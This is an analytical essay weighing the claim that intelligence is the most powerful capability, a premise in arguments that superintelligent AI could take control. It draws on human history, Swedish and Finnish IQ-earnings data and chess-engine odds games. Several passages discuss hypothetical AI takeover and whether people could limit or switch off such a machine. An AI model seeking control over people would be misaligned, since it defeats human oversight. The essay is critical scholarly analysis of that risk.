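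## The argument that intelligence is the most extreme capability

The usual case for intelligence begins with humans. In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky describes the world five million years ago, when the ancestors of lions and wolves hunted with teeth and claws and their prey had evolved shells, horns and venom. He ranks the human brain, three pounds of wet grey tissue that looks harmless beside these weapons, among the most powerful things in the known universe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a similar contrast between strong muscles and clever brains. The first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, is titled "Humanity's Special Power", according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 1*.

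The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, which he thought could lead to utopia or to human extermination.

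Together these sources suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Humans control more of the world than any other species.
2. Intelligence explains why.
3. Intelligence is a meta-capability. An agent can use it to obtain strength, speed, energy and weapons, so it reaches at least as far as they do.
4. Much higher intelligence than ours is possible, and it would reach further still.

One forecast about AI applies this conclusion to a superintelligent opponent. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists among its explicit premises that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.

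### How much humans control

Humans are a tiny part of life on Earth by weight. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that all living things contain about 550 gigatonnes of carbon (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes). Humans account for about 0.06 gigatonnes, livestock for about 0.1, and all wild mammals together for about 0.007. Humans and livestock therefore make up roughly 96% of the world's mammals by weight.

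Haberl and colleagues estimated in 2007 that humans appropriate about 24% of the plant growth that would otherwise occur on land each year. Elhacham and colleagues calculated in 2020 that human-made objects, mostly concrete, gravel, bricks and asphalt, weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all living things.

Not all of this is control, because people didn't aim for all of it. Farmers wanted the cattle and builders wanted the concrete, but harvests make up only about half of the 24%. Most of the rest is plant growth lost because fields and towns are less productive than the vegetation they replaced, which nobody intended. Weight alone also proves little, since Antarctic krill weigh nearly as much as humanity and bacteria contain over a thousand times as much carbon as humans do.

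Klotz objects to judging a species' success by its technology, culture and changes to the environment, because the people judging are intelligent animals and these are what intelligent animals are good at. A cheetah that could think about evolution might decide that speed matters most. Klotz proposes persistence as a more neutral measure, because it applies to every form of life and because a species must survive to achieve anything else. Cyanobacteria have existed for about three billion years. Horseshoe crabs have changed little in 450 million years, 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

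Klotz also describes disadvantages of large brains. The brain is about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Birds with relatively large brains die less often in the wild, but large-brained mammals are more likely to go extinct because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, small bodies, varied diets and burrows helped animals survive. Klotz finds no sign that intelligence helped, and mammals' brains grew mainly afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left empty.

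Persistence is different from control. Horseshoe crabs have lasted a very long time, but drug companies now catch several hundred thousand of them a year and draw their blood to test medicines for bacterial contamination. Whether the crabs remain common depends partly on human fishing rules. That would be true even if nobody valued intelligence, so control isn't only a measure that favors those who have it. A lineage's survival also isn't a capability in the sense of something an agent would achieve if it tried, because no horseshoe crab tries to preserve its lineage.

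The comparison also sets a single species against whole groups. Cyanobacteria are an entire phylum, and the horseshoe crabs of 450 million years ago were not the same species as those alive today. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so the 300,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* shows only that it is young. The finding about large-brained mammals can also count in favor of intelligence, because the main threats to them today are hunting and habitat loss caused by people, who have even more of the trait that supposedly makes these mammals vulnerable.

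Cyanobacteria are a better example for Klotz than horseshoe crabs, because humans have very little control over cyanobacteria. In 2014 a bloom in Lake Erie contaminated the water supply of Toledo, Ohio, and left about half a million people without drinkable tap water for roughly three days. This doesn't refute the premise that humans control more of the world than any other *species*, because the cyanobacteria weren't in control either. But humans dominate large animals, forests and farmland far more than microbes.

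Klotz's most serious point concerns how long human control will last. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers its own species. It is doubtful that it's the only one, since cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of their time. But a species that destroys itself no longer controls anything, so anyone who claims that intelligence brings the most control has to specify over what period.

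Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is too short to establish whether intelligence helps or harms a species' chances of lasting, and that an intelligent species might prevent extinctions that others can't. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. But Dimorphos is about 160 metres across, while the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was around 10 kilometres across, with roughly 250,000 times the volume.

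### Whether intelligence explains it

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a single case. Across the animal kingdom, more intelligence doesn't reliably bring more control. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of elephants and gnats. Elephants are much cleverer, but they don't rule gnats, and they don't obviously have more control over their environment.

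A defender can reply that intelligence matters enormously only above some threshold, which humans have crossed and elephants haven't. This is plausible, but it weakens the argument's later steps. If humans gained their advantage by crossing a threshold, we can't infer from their case that each further increase in intelligence will bring a similar advantage. Heating water to its boiling point turns it into steam, but heating the steam another hundred degrees causes no comparable change.

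The timing is a further problem, because human power grew much later than the human brain did. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people's power has grown enormously while their biology has hardly changed. In *Better without AI*, David Chapman makes the stronger claim that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until technologies began to accumulate in the last few thousand. That probably goes too far, since early humans had fire and spears and had spread over most of the planet long before they farmed. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes the growth of human power as a gradual process that sped up in recent centuries and owed as much to cultural evolution as to biology.

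Grace illustrates the role of culture by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also benefits from better coordination. He has banks and instant messaging, while Alice might have only an occasional gathering of several tribes.

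Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* is the best-known account of how people copy useful methods, improve them slightly and pass them on. Henrich describes a small group of Inuit in north-west Greenland who no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members. Their numbers fell, and they recovered these skills only around 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. There is no reason to think the survivors were less intelligent than their parents, and they had a strong incentive to reinvent the kayak, but nobody did in those roughly forty years.

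#### What the children did better

If culture explains human power, we still need to know why humans have so much more of it than other apes. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested one answer by giving the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who could talk but had never been to school. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, telling which of two quantities was larger, or working out which tool would reach something. The others were social. For example, an experimenter demonstrated the solution to a problem that was hard to work out alone, or pointed or looked towards the place where a reward was hidden.

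| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | About 68% | About 68% | About 59% |
| Social tests | About 74% | About a third | About a third |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees at physical problems but about twice as well at social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans have special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills help them acquire everything else their culture offers.

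There are two reasons to treat this comparison with caution. First, the experimenters were human, so the apes had to interpret the behaviour of another species. Second, the children were toddlers. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, but they have had years of teaching, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from that and how much from better reasoning.

The result suggests that the important difference lay in a particular cognitive ability, learning from a demonstration, rather than in problem-solving generally. Most psychologists' definitions of intelligence include this ability, so intelligence is still part of the explanation. But an AI system could be superhuman at puzzles without being good at learning from demonstrations.

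#### Two causes that need each other

Asking whether intelligence or culture explains human power is a little like asking whether the length or the width of a field explains its area. We can see this by combining two species with two cultural situations:

| | Little accumulated culture | Modern culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Chimpanzee** | Forages with simple tools | Viki, raised in a family home, learned about four spoken words |
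| **Human** | Alice spends the day getting water | Bob orders drinks from other continents |

Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in the late 1940s. Her vocal tract partly explains why she spoke so little, but no chimpanzee raised by people has learned to read a manual or run a business. Only modern humans, who have both a human brain and accumulated culture, have great power. Without either one, nearly all of that power disappears. Each is therefore responsible for nearly the whole difference, and their shares add up to almost 200%, so no further evidence would let us split the credit between them.

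Accumulation also depends on somebody having new ideas. As *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* puts it, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". Each innovator may add very little, but if nobody added anything, Bob would live like Alice.

So the second premise is true if it means that human power requires intelligence, but not if it means that an individual human's intelligence is enough to produce that power. Clearer Thinking (2023), which publishes educational tools, gives a more accurate version, crediting human power to "intelligence, learning, and coordination" and asking what would happen if AI systems were better at all three.

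Yudkowsky prefers a broad sense of "intelligence" that would cover the whole list. When people say that success takes more than intelligence, he answers that charisma comes from the brain, not the kidneys. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to his book with Soares, compares intelligence to an engine, a term it applies to anything that turns other forms of energy into motion, from a rocket to a hamster's muscles. This broad sense explains much more of human success, but it also makes it easier to switch between meanings, as *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds Bostrom's argument does.

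#### What this means for a very intelligent machine

Grace concludes from Alice and Bob that an AI system twice as intelligent as any person can buy or use a larger share of the same technology as everyone else, but doesn't automatically get technology that is twice as good. About a hundred thousand people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If each had contributed equally, a newcomer who did the work of ten would have added 0.01% to the total. Even with von Neumann, an extraordinary mathematician, the project took several years.

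Grace concedes in a footnote that some tasks don't work this way. Suppose several people can solve math problems of difficulty level 9, but nobody can solve one at level 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve one either, and the first AI that can is ahead of the whole species, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. Whether a small lead over individuals becomes a lead over society therefore depends on whether progress comes from many combined contributions or from a single mind having a very difficult idea.

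Grace also concedes that her account may make AI systems *more* dangerous than the simple story about individual intelligence suggests. Her best guess is that they will easily outdo humans at extracting information from humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. An AI that has read most of the internet would have the culture that, on her account, Alice lacked.

It may also lack knowledge that isn't written down, such as the habits people pick up at work or the knowledge built into a factory, which the owner can use without understanding it. Much of what Bob can do depends on being a citizen, an employee or a customer, and people could refuse to give AI systems rights, wages or positions of authority. If an AI's earnings go to its owners, it can do a great deal of valuable work without becoming more powerful itself. Grace presents this as a possibility, and argues that the outcome depends on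 what people allow as well as on how intelligent the machines are.

### When one capability produces another

The third premise requires only that intelligence can obtain the other capabilities, even if it hasn't worked alone in the past. Yudkowsky makes fun of people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, since it took intelligence to invent guns. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technology research. He suggests that an AI with another of the six, skill at improving its own intelligence, could use it to acquire the other five.

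Human energy use illustrates this argument well. A resting adult runs on about 100 watts. Humanity uses fuel and electricity at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, or 2,500 watts per person. So the average person uses about 25 times the power her body needs at rest, although her muscles are no stronger than her ancestors' were.

The next step in the premise, from "intelligence can produce this" to "intelligence is at least as extreme as this", relies on the rule that a capability is at least as extreme as any other it can produce. Stated so generally, the rule leads to absurd results. Reproduction would be at least as extreme as intelligence because it produces every brain, and so would photosynthesis because it produces the food that brains need.

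Money and authority are harder cases, because they can be used to obtain intelligence almost as easily as intelligence can be used to obtain them. A company can hire engineers, and a government can set up a research programme. Under the rule, a capability is at least as extreme as any other it can produce. Clever people can get rich and rich people can hire clever ones, so intelligence and money would have to be equally extreme. The same is true of any two capabilities that can each produce the other, so the rule can't show that intelligence is more extreme than money or authority.

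#### Who directs the result

A more careful rule would give credit only when the producer keeps control of what it produces. A farmer gets credit for the ox's strength because the ox pulls where he wants, but a blacksmith who makes a sword for a king doesn't get credit for the king's conquests.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project were closer to the blacksmith. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without giving the country a chance to surrender on public terms. The petition didn't reach Truman before the bombs fell. The scientists' intelligence was essential to making the bomb, but other people decided how the bomb was used. An AI system that designs weapons for an army could be in the same position, unless it can also influence how the army uses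 them.

#### What the producer needs

Intelligence redirects existing strength and energy rather than creating them, and this takes materials, time and usually other people's cooperation. Even the farmer with the ox needed a suitable animal. Before Europeans arrived, nobody in the Americas ploughed with oxen. People there were as intelligent as people elsewhere and had domesticated maize, potatoes and llamas, but there were no native cattle, and horses had died out thousands of years before.

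An intelligent agent can often obtain the missing inputs too, by earning money for materials or persuading people to help. But it still needs at least one opportunity it didn't create, just as the prisoner needed a guard to talk to.

Grace separates two assumptions that are easy to confuse. Suppose Charlotte is competing with David. The first assumption is that if Charlotte starts with more control, her share of control will tend to grow. The second is that if Charlotte is more *intelligent*, her share will come to exceed David's even if he starts with more of everything else, such as money, allies and social standing. Grace knows of no good reason to believe either. The third premise needs something like the second assumption. The first would favour whoever already has more control, which at present means people.

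#### What money can't buy

Intelligence and money aren't symmetrical in one respect. Money and authority can command capabilities that already exist, but adding a new kind of capability takes discovery, which requires thought, or at least trial and error and somebody who notices the result. Nathan Rothschild, who may have been the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infected abscess. An ordinary course of antibiotics would probably have saved him, but he couldn't buy one because antibiotics didn't exist yet.

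The best reason to treat intelligence as special among meta-capabilities seems to be that it expands what agents can do, while money mostly determines who gets to do what is already possible. Over a century, the new abilities may matter more than who had the old ones. For example, any hospital today could treat Rothschild's illness.

Intelligence makes new things possible for a whole civilisation over a long period, but it doesn't follow that one intelligent agent can do the same quickly, or that it will be the one who benefits. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928, but patients couldn't get it in quantity until the 1940s, after other scientists had purified it and governments and drug companies had paid for mass production. A rich patron in 1836 could also have paid for medical research, and might have brought antibiotics forward for others, if not for himself.

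### How the rivals compare

Besides intelligence, the most serious candidates for the most extreme capability are coordination, reproduction, energy and legal authority, because each can have enormous effects with very little intelligence involved.

| Rival | What it can do with little intelligence | What it depends on | Can it obtain intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Termites build mounds that no termite could plan | Communication, and trust or shared interests | Yes, by pooling many minds |
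| Reproduction | Viruses kill millions of people | Food or hosts | Through evolution, very slowly |
| Energy | Storms and asteroids wreck whole regions | Something to direct it, if it is to serve an aim | Not by itself, though every mind needs it |
| Legal authority | A dull ruler's orders move armies | Other people's obedience | Yes, by hiring or commanding experts |

*Energy* is the weakest rival to intelligence as a source of control. The Sun gives off vastly more power than humanity uses, but it has no aims and so controls nothing. An agent with aims needs energy to achieve them, but extra energy is useless until someone works out how to use it.

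*Reproduction* produces faster growth than almost anything else. A bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would have 2⁷² descendants after a day. If each weighed a trillionth of a gram, together they would weigh more than 4,000 tonnes. In practice, the exponential growth stops within hours because the bacteria run out of food and can't plan how to get more.

Smallpox pitted human intelligence against a virus's ability to reproduce. The virus had no intelligence, yet it killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox protected people against smallpox, but people kept dying of it for most of the next two centuries. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign, with teams that traced cases and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural infection occurred in 1977. People used their intelligence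 to develop the vaccine, and later a version that survived tropical heat, but eradicating the disease also required rival governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to cooperate in distributing it.

The outcome favours intelligence over reproduction in the long run, but it also shows why coordination is a more serious rival. A clever idea achieved only part of what it could until enough people acted on it together. People who coordinate well can also achieve things that none of them understands, and they can recruit the cleverer people they need.

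AI systems may make the distinction between intelligence and coordination less important. Good (1962) remarked that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or many. Their achievements would be the same either way, but we would credit them to intelligence rather than coordination only if we counted the machines as one.

Corporations are a useful comparison because they already combine many minds. Grace rewrites the argument for AI catastrophe with "corporations" in place of "AI systems". Corporations pursue goals that don't fully match humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. If greater ability inevitably led to control, they should have taken over. They do cause serious problems, but people and governments have mostly kept them in check. One could reply that corporations consist of humans, who can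 object or resign, and that they aren't much more intelligent than the governments that regulate them. Both replies are reasonable, but if they are right, the outcome depends on what the agent is made of and whom it faces, as well as on its ability.

*Legal authority* is a kind of coordination, and while it lasts, it can easily beat intelligence. A court can freeze a brilliant fraudster's bank account, and the fraudster then has to persuade somebody to release the money. But authority has a narrower reach than intelligence, because nobody can stop a disease or create a new source of energy by decree.

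On this comparison, energy and reproduction give less control than intelligence because they can't be directed at a goal without it. People with legal authority can win any number of particular contests, but they can't use that authority to discover anything. Intelligence is less clearly ahead of coordination. The human record supports the claim that intelligence combined with coordination and accumulated knowledge reaches further than anything else on Earth, but it includes no example of intelligence reaching that far without them.

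### What the fourth premise has to show

Even if intelligence explained all of human power, the conclusion would still depend on what happens above the human level. Someone who argues that much higher intelligence is possible has to establish several separate claims.

There has to be enough room for machines to outperform large organisations at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and engineering. Surpassing an individual isn't enough, because an AI that sought control would face organisations whose members have tools, including other AI systems. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement beyond what these organisations can do, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

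The improvement also has to be in intelligence. *Can intelligence explode* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. That would be a huge advantage in some contests. But if it had only the thoughts that the person would have had in that year, it would reach the same conclusions as her, just sooner.

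The argument also requires that more intelligence bring more control. But a machine might keep improving at abstract reasoning while its influence levelled off, because the remaining obstacles were a shortage of materials or people's refusal to cooperate.

Good's argument is often taken to show that intelligence will grow without limit once machines design machines, but it doesn't establish this, because a sequence of improvements can continue forever and still approach a ceiling. Suppose that the first machine improves on human designers by 10 units on some scale, and that each later machine adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never reaches 20, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said. An explosion requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly, which depends on how hard it is to design better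 minds. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats Good's argument as the basic argument for an explosion to ever greater levels, and Thorstad, a critic of the idea, names Chalmers and Bostrom among its leading philosophical defenders. Estimating how far intelligence could go requires evidence about physical, computational and practical limits.

Finally, the argument requires that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees, as people sometimes say. Vinding thinks this analogy is misleading, because chimpanzees can hardly understand human science or politics, whereas humans have general concepts from physics and computer science that would apply to any future intelligence. We might be unable to follow a superintelligence's plans in detail and still know that it needs energy, can't send signals faster than light, and can't decrypt a message if the encrypted text contains too little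 information to recover it.

This gives people some idea of how to limit such a machine, whereas chimpanzees never had any idea how to limit us. But it doesn't guarantee that people could limit the machine. A chess beginner who understands every rule that binds a grandmaster, and can check that each move is legal, still loses to the grandmaster.

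## What intelligence buys: evidence from people and contests

People's careers are one check on how much control intelligence brings, since people differ in intelligence and compete for money, office and influence. Grace doubts that it brings much. People with an IQ of 130, which about one person in 44 reaches, seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world. Grace adds that clever people often become famous by displaying their cleverness, as novelists and comedians do, while the scientists and engineers who use theirs to make decisions less often become rich.

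One reader of Grace's essay replied that studies usually measure IQ only up to about 130, while the people with the most money and power probably score higher. Sweden is a good place to check, because its armed forces tested nearly every young man for decades and the state recorded what those men did later.

### Pay

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages. Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this, because theories of social stratification hold that family background and accumulated advantages matter more than ability for reaching the top.

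Finland doesn't show the same plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used similar army tests and measured earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45, for about 336,000 men. Average ability rose faster near the top:

| Rank in earnings | Average rank in cognitive score | Bell-curve model |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60th percentile | 60th |
| 90th percentile | 68th | 65th |
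| Top 1% | 80th | 80th |

The last column shows what we would expect if earnings and scores both followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.42, a value chosen to fit the bottom row. The model also fits the other two rows fairly well, so we don't need a special explanation for the Finnish pattern. The Finnish records also blur differences among the highest wages, which would tend to hide a rise at the top rather than create one.

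In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) found nearly the same pattern in Norway as in Finland, in samples of over 350,000 men from each country. Terviö could not explain why Sweden looked different. Until someone explains the difference, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence that intelligence stops mattering among the highest earners.

Even in Finland, though, only 29% of the men in the top 1% of earners scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a further finding from *Steeper at the Top* that some high-scoring men earn very little, but hardly any top earners have very low scores. A reasonable score therefore seems close to necessary for very high pay, but a high score is not enough.

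Pay is also an imperfect measure of what intelligence achieves. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg's *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (2018) found that the finance industry's wage premium surged although its workers' talent did not improve, either on average or at the top. Invention looks more closely tied to test scores. In Finnish patent research by Aghion and colleagues, cited by Terviö, about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

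### Companies and governments

Running an organisation is closer to control than earning a high wage is. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used test results for 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. When each man was 18, the army tested his cognitive ability, recorded his height and had a psychologist interview him and rate qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

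The median chief executive of a company with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) earned more than 99.9% of the men. His cognitive score was higher than only 83% of theirs, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114, so chief executives in this group don't seem to typically score above 130. His interview score was higher than 92% of the men's, and he was taller than 74% of them.

Adams and colleagues then combined the three traits, weighting each by how strongly it predicted that a man would become a chief executive. The weights were 58% for the interview, 31% for the cognitive score and 12% for height. An extra centimetre of height helped about as much as 0.9 IQ points. On the combined measure, the median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 95% of the men.

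That is impressive, but only 148 men in the data ran companies this large. If boards had chosen only on the combined measure, these men would have been the 148 highest scorers out of 1.3 million, or roughly the top 0.01%. Instead, more than 60,000 men scored higher than the median of those 148.

Many of those 60,000 may never have wanted the job, but about 18,000 of them worked in corporate management, more than 100 times the number who ran large companies. It is hard to believe that nearly all of these managers were uninterested in promotion. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, connections and luck may explain the difference.

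In politics, more powerful positions tend to go to men with higher scores. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the same army tests to records of Swedish candidates. Average cognitive scores rose from unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils to elected councillors, then to mayors, who scored 0.68 SDs above the population, and to members of parliament, who scored 0.84 SDs above it. Yet the highest scores belonged to people in other jobs. The table gives averages for 2011 on the army's nine-point scale, where the population averages a little over 5 on both measures:

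| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

People who study government score higher on intelligence than people who govern, but much lower on leadership. This fits both Patel's observation that physicists don't run the world and his critics' reply that power depends on other traits as well as intelligence.

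Family background explains only part of why elected politicians score higher on cognitive tests than the general population. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings and found that the gap in scores was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

Adams and colleagues made a similar comparison for income. A brother who scored one standard deviation higher than another earned about 7% more. This probably understates the effect of ability, because the calculation controls for education and whether a man runs a company. Cleverer men may earn more partly because they get more education and better jobs, and those gains should count as results of intelligence.

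### Why intelligence can look unimportant among winners

Success in these careers depends on several traits, which can make intelligence look less important among successful people than it is. Suppose success is the sum of intelligence and drive, which are independent, matter equally and follow bell curves. The correlation between intelligence and success is then 0.71 in the whole population, but only about 0.30 among the most successful 1%. It is lower in this group because everyone in it has a high total, so their success varies little.

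Intelligence and drive are also negatively correlated within the group, at about −0.82, although they are unrelated in the population. This is because anyone who reached the top with ordinary intelligence needed exceptional drive, and vice versa. Someone who studied only prime ministers might conclude that clever people lack drive.

This effect can't explain the Swedish plateau, however, because in the model average intelligence keeps rising with success all the way up, and each percentile near the top adds more than the last, as in Finland. A plateau requires the highest pay to depend on something barely related to ability, such as inherited position or rare, enormous luck.

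The army tests may also miss abilities that matter for gaining control. The cognitive test covers reasoning, vocabulary, spatial puzzles and technical understanding, but not negotiation or judging whom to trust. Those skills count as intelligence in Yudkowsky's broad sense, which includes charisma, and the psychologist's interview probably picks up some of them. That would help explain why the interview predicts who becomes a chief executive better than the test does. But the interview also rates emotional stability and energy, which are hard to call intelligence in any useful sense, so we can't attribute all of its predictive power to social intelligence.

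### Nations

The economist Garett Jones, whom Dwarkesh Patel cites on his podcast's site, argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that intelligence matters more for countries than for individuals. He estimates that a person with one more IQ point earns roughly 1% more, but a country whose average is one point higher produces roughly 6% more per person. He argues that intelligent people benefit those around them by saving more, cooperating more and choosing better economic policies. They can also run delicate processes, such as making semiconductors, in which one worker's mistake ruins everyone else's work.

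Jones compares the size of the effects, which matters because a stronger correlation between countries would show little. Suppose each person's income depended on her own test score and a large amount of luck, and nobody's intelligence helped anyone else. The correlation between test scores and income would be weak between individuals but nearly perfect between countries of millions, where good and bad luck cancel out. An extra IQ point would still raise income by the same percentage in both cases, so a gap between 1% and 6% needs some other explanation.

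The main criticism is that the national scores are unreliable. A widely used set comes from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen. In 2002 they had test results for only 81 of the 185 countries they covered, and they estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Many of their samples were small or unrepresentative. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and put the average for sub-Saharan Africa at about 82, compared with Lynn and Vanhanen's figure of below 70.

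Jones also uses international school tests, which sample pupils more carefully and show a similar pattern. That answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't establish whether higher scores make countries richer or wealth raises scores. Rich countries have better food, health care and schools, all of which raise test scores, so some of the 6% is probably an effect of wealth on scores.

If even part of Jones's account is right, much of the benefit of a person's intelligence goes to other people. A society with many intelligent members could then become much more powerful, even if none of them gained much individually.

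### How wide the human range is

All these studies compare people with other people. Someone who expects a superintelligence to take control can reply that human minds are nearly identical, so studying the small differences between them tells us little about the effects of a much larger gap. If all adults were between 170 and 171 centimetres tall, a study of basketball players would hardly show that height matters.

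Grace answers that in some skills the human range is wide, and uses chess as her example. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If one player is rated *d* points higher, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.91 per game. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, which means the weaker player can expect about one point from 100,000 games. She cites guesses from an online forum that put the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800 points. So the gap between a poor player and the world champion may be at least as large as the gap between random moves and an amateur. Computers took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating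 the world champion in 1997.

Her reply refutes the general claim that people hardly differ, but it doesn't show that they differ as much in the abilities that bring control. Much of the range in chess comes from practice. A grandmaster who beats a beginner every time may have studied for twenty years, and may be no better than the beginner at persuading voters. Political skill has no equivalent of the Elo rating, so we don't know how widely it varies. If it varies as widely as chess skill, the modest results from Sweden are strong evidence against the power of intelligence, but if it varies little, they are weaker evidence about machines.

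### Chess with a piece missing

Chess also lets us measure how much skill is worth in resources. Players have long made uneven games fairer by having the stronger player start without a piece, which they call giving odds. By the usual rough values, a pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The missing piece works like the extra starting money in the proposed test with two AI-run businesses.

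In 2016 the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the ten best players in the world. Komodo gave small handicaps, such as a pawn, and won one game and drew three. Each side had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. In 2020 Komodo played David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, without one of its knights and lost 5–1. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

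Under the Elo formula, a score of 5–1 corresponds to a lead of about 280 points. Smerdon's rating was about 2,500, so Komodo played at roughly 2,200 without a knight. Lists of engine ratings put it above 3,300 with all its pieces. Playing without the knight lowered its rating by about 1,100 points, and its lead of at least 800 points in skill did not make up for that. These numbers are rough, because six games are a small sample and engine ratings come mostly from games between engines.

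Newer engines do better with the same handicap. Volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero have trained versions specifically for games that the engine starts with a piece missing. These versions keep the position complicated and wait for the opponent to make a mistake. Without a knight, Leela has beaten grandmasters at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Without a rook, it can still challenge many masters at blitz. Without its queen, it beats many club players, but a grandmaster with time to think should usually win.

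An odds match, in which a chess engine starts with fewer pieces than its opponent, measures how much material the engine's greater skill can offset against that opponent at that time limit. The engine catches up only when its opponent makes mistakes. People make more mistakes when they have less time, so the engine's skill can offset more material in faster games. An engine that started without its queen would lose to a perfect player, however good the engine was. It would also lose to a grandmaster who could consult an equally strong engine, because the two sides would then differ only in material.

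The lesson for conflicts outside chess is limited, and the differences don't all point the same way:

- The rules are fixed. A clever player can't invent a new piece, as physicists invented a new weapon, so chess may understate what intelligence can do.
- Both players see the whole board. In war or business, an agent may reason perfectly from false information, so chess may overstate the value of calculation.
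- The players have equal standing. They take turns, and neither can order the other to stop, freeze its assets or switch it off. An AI system that competes with a government has no such guarantee.

### Small leads and large ones

The testable version of the claim about intelligence assumes that everyone starts with equal resources and access. For differences of one or two standard deviations, the comparison between Swedish brothers comes closest to this test, though they don't start with exactly the same advantages. It suggests that greater ability brings a real but modest gain. An unusually clever person has a better chance of high pay and high office than a less clever sibling, but someone with better connections or more drive can easily do better.

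We can't reliably extend these results to machines. If each SD added 7% to income without limit, a machine 20 SDs above the average person would earn about 3.9 times the average, while Swedish men who ran large companies earned about 12 times as much as other men. But nobody in the Swedish data was anywhere near 20 SDs above average. A machine that far ahead might solve problems that no person can, and its income could then jump rather than rise by a steady percentage.

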